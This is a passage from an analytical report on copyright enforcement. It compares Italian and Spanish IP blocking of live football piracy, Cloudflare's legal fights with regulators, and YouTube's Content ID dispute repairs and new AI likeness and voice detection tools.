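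This is a good argument for acting during the match, but not for the rest of the procedure. Suppose a match lasts 120 minutes and every minute is worth the same. If a rights holder reports a stream at kick-off and providers take the full 30 minutes to block it, the block protects 75% of the match. Adding a ten-minute check by a person would reduce that to 67%, a real but modest loss. Checking whether an address is shared needn't delay the block, because software can do it before the match. OONI, for example, looked up all 9.2 million domains four times a day.

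The need for speed also does not explain why a block should outlast the match. If an Italian site owner waits five days for an address to be unblocked, the league benefits for at most two of those 120 hours, unless pirates use the address again the following weekend.

In 2023 the EU's intellectual property office published expert advice on blocking. According to the advice, blocking IP addresses may be the only practical option when a hosting company won't cooperate, but blocks should exclude addresses known to be shared and be limited to the live event. Spain mostly limits blocks to live events but still blocks shared addresses. Italy has a list of addresses and domains that nobody may block, but it keeps its blocks in place indefinitely.

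The leagues could object that pirates would be able to avoid blocking by using shared addresses if those were exempt. This is a serious objection, since Tebas has said that 35 to 45% of the addresses LaLiga blocks belong to Cloudflare. Whether there is a better answer depends largely on Cloudflare.

### Cloudflare's interest in the outcome

Cloudflare opposes both systems and has money at stake. Blocks make its service less reliable for its customers, and complying with orders to block sites costs it money. Some of the pirates are also Cloudflare users. Piracy Monitor's *Italian regulator levies €14 million fine against Cloudflare for transporting protected content* quotes AGCOM's statement that Cloudflare carried a "very large percentage" of the sites AGCOM had ordered blocked.

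Because Cloudflare can see which site a visitor wants, it can block one pirate site without affecting others at the same IP address. It does this in France. Van der Sar reports in *Cloudflare Keeps 1.1.1.1 Out of Piracy Blocking, Escapes Penalties in France* that a Paris court accepted the approach in 2026 and refused the broadcaster Canal+'s request for penalties of €50,000 per site per day. If Cloudflare did the same for LaLiga within minutes of a report, LaLiga would have little reason to get Cloudflare's shared addresses blocked. Leagues would still have to trust Cloudflare to act quickly, and somebody would have to check the reports.

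In February 2025, Italy's AGCOM ordered Cloudflare to block what rights holders reported through Piracy Shield, including on its public DNS service, which people anywhere can use. Cloudflare refused, arguing that filtering the service would be "impossible" without hurting performance, according to TorrentFreak's *Italy Fines Cloudflare €14 Million for Refusing to Block Pirate Sites*. In January 2026, AGCOM announced a fine of €14.2 million, which PPC Land's *Cloudflare faces €14.2 million fine from Italian regulator over piracy enforcement* puts at 1% of the company's global revenue. AGCOM commissioner Elisa Giomi voted against the fine.

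Cloudflare challenged the order and the fine, arguing among other things that AGCOM hadn't checked whether the reports were reliable or weighed copyright against freedom of expression. In July 2026 the regional administrative court in Rome rejected the challenges as inadmissible, late or unfounded, according to Punto Informatico's *Prima vittoria di AGCOM*. Cloudflare said it would appeal to Italy's highest administrative court. In a statement carried by Radiocor's *Piracy Shield*, it objected that private parties could block lawful sites with no right of appeal. That is an overstatement, because site owners can complain to AGCOM, though they must first find out that their site has been blocked.

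The European Commission has criticised Piracy Shield without trying to stop it. In a June 2025 letter, the Commission praised Italy's efforts against live piracy but asked for "sufficient controls and safeguards to avoid overblocking", as MLex's *Italy urged to strengthen content safeguards in EU anti-piracy reforms* (2025) reports. Techdirt's *As Site Blocking Is Increasing, European Commission Subtly Slaps Down Italy’s Piracy* (2025) quotes the letter's objection that Piracy Shield limited the procedure for undoing an error to 24 hours after the report. The Commission saw no good reason for the limit and warned that it could let mistakes persist.

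### Getting a site unblocked

| | Uploader with a Content ID claim | Owner of a site blocked in Italy | Owner of a site blocked in Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| How they find out | YouTube emails them | They look the site up on AGCOM's page, if they suspect a block | Visitors complain, or volunteers who track the blocks notice |
| How they can object | Dispute form | Request to AGCOM, showing that nothing illegal is going on | Cloudflare has tried the courts |
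| Who decides | The claimant | AGCOM | A judge |
| How long it takes | Up to 30 days | Up to 5 days from the request | The block usually ends after the match, then may return at the next one |

On paper, the owner of a site blocked in Italy is better off than the uploader, because the decision is faster and someone other than the person who requested the block makes it. But it is hard for owners to find out that their sites are blocked. AGCOM has reportedly refused requests for the full list, and its look-up page, introduced in 2025, only helps people who already suspect Piracy Shield. For example, a baker in Tirana whose site loads normally at home has no reason to check an Italian regulator's website.

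Keeping the list secret seems to hide the blocks from bystanders more than from pirates, who already notice when their Italian audience disappears. Of 6,630 blocked domains that Sommese and colleagues could follow, 4,039 later used at least one new address that wasn't on the list. Not all of these were evading the block, since websites also change addresses for ordinary reasons. Publishing the list could still help viewers find pirate streams, and might help pirates avoid the blocks.

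In Spain the main obstacle is that nobody accepts responsibility for the harm to bystanders. Cloudflare took its case to the Constitutional Court in June 2025 (Pastor, 2025, *Los bloqueos de IP de LaLiga amenazan la próxima temporada*). A year later, the lower house of parliament wanted to ban the blocks (Bustos, 2026, *Tebas tiene coartada para seguir bloqueando internet durante el Mundial*), but the blocks resumed with the new season. In September, Bustos (2026, *El Gobierno y el Poder Judicial se lavan las manos*) found that the government and the judiciary both disclaimed responsibility for the harm to third parties.

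LaLiga says the courts have approved its blocking. It repeated this in December 2026, when Proton, a Swiss company that sells private email and VPN services, complained of 217,081 blocking entries, including one for its logo. LaLiga denied the accusation, according to El Folio's *Proton denuncia 217.000 entradas de LaLiga, incluido su logo* (2026). The court did authorise the blocking, but if the applicants choose the successor addresses themselves, that approval doesn't show that a judge considered who else was using those addresses.

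Customers could put pressure on their internet providers, but switching wouldn't help much because most of the large ones apply the blocks. Telefónica also sells the football broadcasts, which gives it a particular reason not to resist. OONI found that it was among the most consistent providers in applying the blocks, with 144 separate hours in which more than 400,000 domains were affected.

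## What later corrections changed and what they left

YouTube has been repairing Content ID for far longer than Italy and Spain have had their blocking systems. Several repairs followed complaints from uploaders, and some made a real difference. Most help an uploader get a wrong claim removed, but few correct the database entry that caused it.

### Repairs since 2012

| Year | What YouTube changed | What had gone wrong | Trace in YouTube's figures for late 2023 |
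|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Let uploaders appeal a rejected dispute | The claimant's refusal could be final | 179,008 appeals, of which 97,175 succeeded |
| 2016 | Held ad income during disputes | Disputed videos earned nothing | None |
| 2019 | Limited claims made by hand and improved the tools for editing out music | Claimants took a video's whole income over a few seconds of music | Manual claims were 0.37% of the total, with no figure from before 2019 to compare |
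| 2021 | Warned uploaders of likely claims before publication and began publishing reports | Uploaders had no warning, and outsiders had no regular figures | No count of the warnings |
| 2022 | Cut the time for answering an appeal and let some uploaders skip the dispute | Claimants could take months | Uploaders skipped the dispute 94,343 times |

Uploaders pushed for the first three corrections. Alfishawi announced the appeals process on YouTube's behalf in *Improving Content ID* and credited it to user feedback. Tubefilter's *YouTube To Change Content ID Policy* (2016) reports that the decision to hold income followed months of controversy, in which creators complained that Content ID gave claimants too much power. YouTube said the 2022 changes would resolve disputes faster but did not say who had asked for them.

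The appeals process added in 2012 was probably the most important of these corrections. Until then, a claimant's rejection of a dispute over ad income was final. Since then, an appeal has forced the claimant to drop the claim or send a formal takedown notice. Alfishawi also announced software that would hold back doubtful claims for review, and YouTube later clarified that the copyright owner would do the reviewing.

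The 2016 correction is harder to judge. Rosenstein (2016), in *Improving Content ID for creators*, explained that YouTube chose the five-day limit for protecting all of an uploader's income because the vast majority of disputes came within that time. The amount of held income returned to uploaders would show how much the change helped, but YouTube's report on late 2023 doesn't include it.

### The exemption for automatic claims

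By 2019, some music owners were searching for videos that contained a few seconds of their songs and claiming them by hand. In July, YouTube (2019) began requiring these owners to mark exactly where the music appeared, and threatened to withdraw the manual claiming tool from anyone who repeatedly got the times wrong. In August, it announced that owners could no longer use manual claims to collect income from very short or unintentional uses of music, such as a song from a passing car.

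Automatic claims were exempt, although YouTube's *Updates to our manual Content ID claiming policies* acknowledged that they were the vast majority. If Content ID automatically matches the song from the passing car, the song's owner can still take all the video's income. The distinction has some logic, because a person making a manual claim can hear that the music is incidental. But YouTube had called manual claims unfair because they transferred all of a video's revenue however little music it contained, and automatic claims can do the same.

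Later that year, YouTube told creators it had "removed the financial incentive to claim very short and unintentional music use". This was true only of manual claims. YouTube had also warned that some owners who could no longer earn from a short clip might block the video instead. It published no figures showing how many did.

YouTube's current rules protect critics in a similarly limited way. YouTube's *Content Manager responsibilities and feature access* bars claimants from manually blocking videos through Content ID if the videos criticise them and contain excerpts of their work. A claimant who thinks such a video is infringing must send a formal takedown notice, and may not block the video manually even if YouTube rejects the notice. But a claimant that has already set Content ID to block every match doesn't need to act manually, so the rule wouldn't have helped Harry Brewis, whose review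 of *RWBY* ran into that setting.

The 2019 changes also let uploaders clear a manual claim by trimming, muting or replacing the music, as they already could with an automatic one. This helps someone who copied a song without permission, but a lawful uploader gets the income back only by altering the video. YouTube's *Remove copyright-claimed content from videos* warns that since June 2025 nobody can undo such an edit after saving it. *YouTube gives creators 4 AI tracks to clear music copyright claims* (Rijo, 2026) describes the latest option, a choice of AI-generated instrumentals for creators outside the European Economic Area. This might help a travel vlogger, but the cellist would be replacing her own performance.

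### What moved between 2021 and 2025

The dispute rate was the same in 2025 as in early 2021, and claimants still judged disputes first. The share of disputes that uploaders won rose from over 60% to about 67%, but this may be because claimants made more mistakes or ignored more disputes.

YouTube still doesn't ask partners when a copyright expires. Its 2021 report lists titles and ownership rights as examples of the data partners supply with their reference files. YouTube's current rules require a composition's entry to include at least the title and writer, but not the writer's date of death.

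The number of partners with access to Content ID fell over the same period. YouTube says it regularly reviews whether partners still need the system and moves some of them to simpler tools, so some may have lost access only because people rarely copied their work, rather than for abusing the system.

YouTube says it closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for trying to misuse its copyright tools. Very few of these can have belonged to Content ID partners, since there were fewer than 8,000 partners. On the open web form, the share of removal requests that YouTube considered abusive fell from over 8% in early 2021 to a little over 6% in late 2023, and was still above 6% in 2025.

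Later changes also helped small copyright owners. In October 2021 YouTube opened the Copyright Match Tool to anyone who had made a valid removal request. Owners can also ask YouTube to block copies of a removed video, and it blocked more than 4 million such uploads in the second half of 2023. This partly addresses Maria Schneider's complaint that removed works kept coming back. But if the original removal was a mistake, the same feature could presumably stop the rightful owner from posting the video again.

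Wider access also seems to have brought more abuse, as YouTube had warned. The abuse rate for the Copyright Match Tool rose from 0.2% or lower in early 2021 to 0.96% in late 2023. Other changes in those years may have contributed, but the increase supports YouTube's caution about widening access to Content ID itself.

### Why a won dispute frees one video

If the cellist wins her dispute over the Bach suite, the publisher's claim on her video ends, and YouTube's rules forbid the publisher from manually claiming that video again. But the publisher may still be listed in Content ID as the composition's owner, in which case the system can claim her next recording or another cellist's video.

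For her complaint to correct the entry, several things have to happen:

1. She has to dispute the claim. If she mutes the music instead, the claim also ends, but nobody learns that it was wrong.
2. The publisher has to read the dispute. If it doesn't answer within 30 days, YouTube releases her video and the entry can stay as it was.
3. The publisher has to work out what caused the claim and correct it. YouTube warns partners that acting on a single claim "won't necessarily prevent future issues".
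4. The publisher has to release the other wrong claims. YouTube reminds partners to do this as well when they deactivate a faulty reference file.

A complaint can easily stop at the second step, because the dispute only requires the publisher to drop its claim on her video. The publisher may also be earning money from the same error on other videos, so it has little reason to look for the cause.

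Formal takedowns have the same weakness. Media Nov Records runs 500 YouTube channels, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels* (2026). When the company withdrew its request against Samantha Shokin's recording, the withdrawal cleared one video but didn't commit the company to stop making such claims.

### Corrections that reach the whole file

YouTube has a much more powerful procedure of its own, in which a dedicated team uses software and human reviewers to find suspicious reference files. YouTube's *Validate potentially invalid reference content* explains that the partner then has 30 days to exclude the flagged segment or ask for a re-evaluation. If the partner does nothing, YouTube excludes the segment and releases every claim based on it.

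A partner that ignores an uploader's complaint therefore loses its claim on one video, but a partner that ignores a complaint from YouTube's team might lose its claims on thousands.

In 2016 Rosenstein wrote that the team had resolved millions of invalid claims in a year and had acted on millions more before they affected creators. This is the best evidence that YouTube's repairs have helped people who never filed a dispute. Uploaders won roughly 8.7 million disputes in 2025, so if the team still works at the rate Rosenstein described, it may be correcting about as many claims as uploaders do. YouTube's report on late 2023 describes the team but doesn't include the number of files it removed or claims it released.

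An uploader's dispute might reach this team indirectly. YouTube's *Using Content ID* says the company monitors disputes on an ongoing basis, but doesn't say whether a lost dispute leads anyone to check the reference file. Suppose a faulty file has made 1,000 wrong claims and uploaders successfully dispute one in fifty. The file would lose 20 disputes, while an average file with 1,000 claims would lose about 3.5, since uploaders successfully dispute around 0.35% of all claims. An unusually high rate would give YouTube a good reason to check a file, but wouldn't prove the file was faulty, because some owners of good files never answer disputes.

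Small errors would be harder to find this way. If a faulty file had generated only 50 wrong claims, the chance that nobody had successfully disputed any of them would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Catching those errors requires checking the entry itself before it generates any claims.

YouTube also requires each partner to keep invalid reference files below 1% of its catalogue and to have no more than 500 in 30 days. A partner with 100,000 files could have 999 invalid ones without breaking the 1% limit. The limits count files rather than the videos they affect, so a file that takes income from thousands of uploaders counts the same as one that has never matched anything.

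Some of the existing rules would prevent many false claims if partners followed them. YouTube bars reference recordings of public-domain music that are too similar to other recordings, and gives classical music as an example. Yet most of the false claims in the audit by Arnórsson and colleagues named a classical recording that the video didn't contain. YouTube doesn't date the rule, so some of those claims may have come before it. If the rule was already in place, YouTube didn't enforce it well enough to prevent them.

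YouTube has gone further for video games. If a partner registers a cover version of a game's soundtrack, a person must review every match. YouTube explains that matching the melody could otherwise produce many improper claims that "may contradict the wishes of the video game publisher". It could make a similar rule for melodies by composers who died centuries ago, but those composers have no publisher to object to false claims.

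When two reference files overlap, YouTube asks the partner with the newer one to exclude the shared segment or assert ownership, according to YouTube's *Fix reference overlaps*. The cellist has no reference file and so can't trigger this check.

### From songs to faces

YouTube has since built a likeness detection tool to protect participants by searching new uploads for AI-made or AI-altered versions of their faces. *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (YouTube, 2026) says the tool "works similarly to Content ID" and that celebrities can use it without having a channel. It expanded from a pilot to members of the Partner Program in October 2025, then to a test group of politicians and journalists in March 2026 and creators aged 18 and over in May (Rijo, *Likeness detection*, 2026).

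The new tool started with several safeguards that Content ID still lacks. YouTube requires participants to prove their identity with a government document and a short video of their face. The participant or an authorised representative reviews each match before asking for removal. YouTube then decides whether to remove the video, taking into account whether it is parody or satire. YouTube had already adopted this criterion in 2024 for complaints about AI imitations, as Music Business Worldwide's *You can now make takedown requests for AI-generated YouTube videos* reports.

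Some of this was easier to arrange for faces than for music. An identity document can show whose face is on the screen, whereas the ownership of a song may depend on private contracts. There are also probably far fewer face matches to review. But parody is as hard to judge with a face as with a song, and YouTube took on that decision for likeness complaints while still leaving it to the claimant in Content ID disputes.

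The tool also affects people who never signed up for it, because it has to scan every face in a video, including children's, to find participants. YouTube says it immediately discards the data on faces that don't match. YouTube also warns that the tool may flag genuine footage of a participant, which the participant can't have removed under its privacy rules.

The process for uploaders took longer to develop. By August 2026, YouTube could block a video completely over a likeness claim. That month it announced four categories for disputing one, described by Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*:

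- The person gave explicit consent.
- The video is parody, satire or in the public interest.
- Nobody used AI to make or alter the content.
- The person named in the claim doesn't appear in the video.

These fit the likely mistakes well, but they came ten months after the tool's release to the Partner Program. The announcement gave no deadline for deciding a dispute, whereas Content ID disputes have a time limit. It also gave no figures on how many disputes succeed and didn't specify whether a person would review every case.

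Likeness claims carry no strikes and don't let the claimant take any income, so they offer no direct reward for a fraud like MediaMuv's. But an uploader can't keep the video up by giving up the ad money, as they can with most Content ID claims, so a wrongful block can do more damage and a slow decision matters more. If YouTube blocked a satirical video about a political candidate a week before an election, restoring it a month later would do the satirist little good.

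### A singer who sounds like someone else

On 4 December 2026, Diab announced a YouTube tool that finds AI imitations of singing voices. With this tool, too, a person looks at each match first, since the artist chooses whether to leave it up or request its removal. Diab didn't explain in the announcement how an uploader could object, but the dispute categories from August already mention voices, so YouTube may intend uploaders to use those.

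Voices could be harder to judge than faces. If the software mistakes a tribute singer's recording for an AI imitation of a star, and the star's manager asks for its removal, the singer can say that nobody used AI to make it. But she may have to prove that she sang it herself, perhaps with the original recording or a video of the session, and someone at YouTube would have to examine the evidence. If she won, YouTube would also need to note that the voice was hers, or her next song could draw the same claim.
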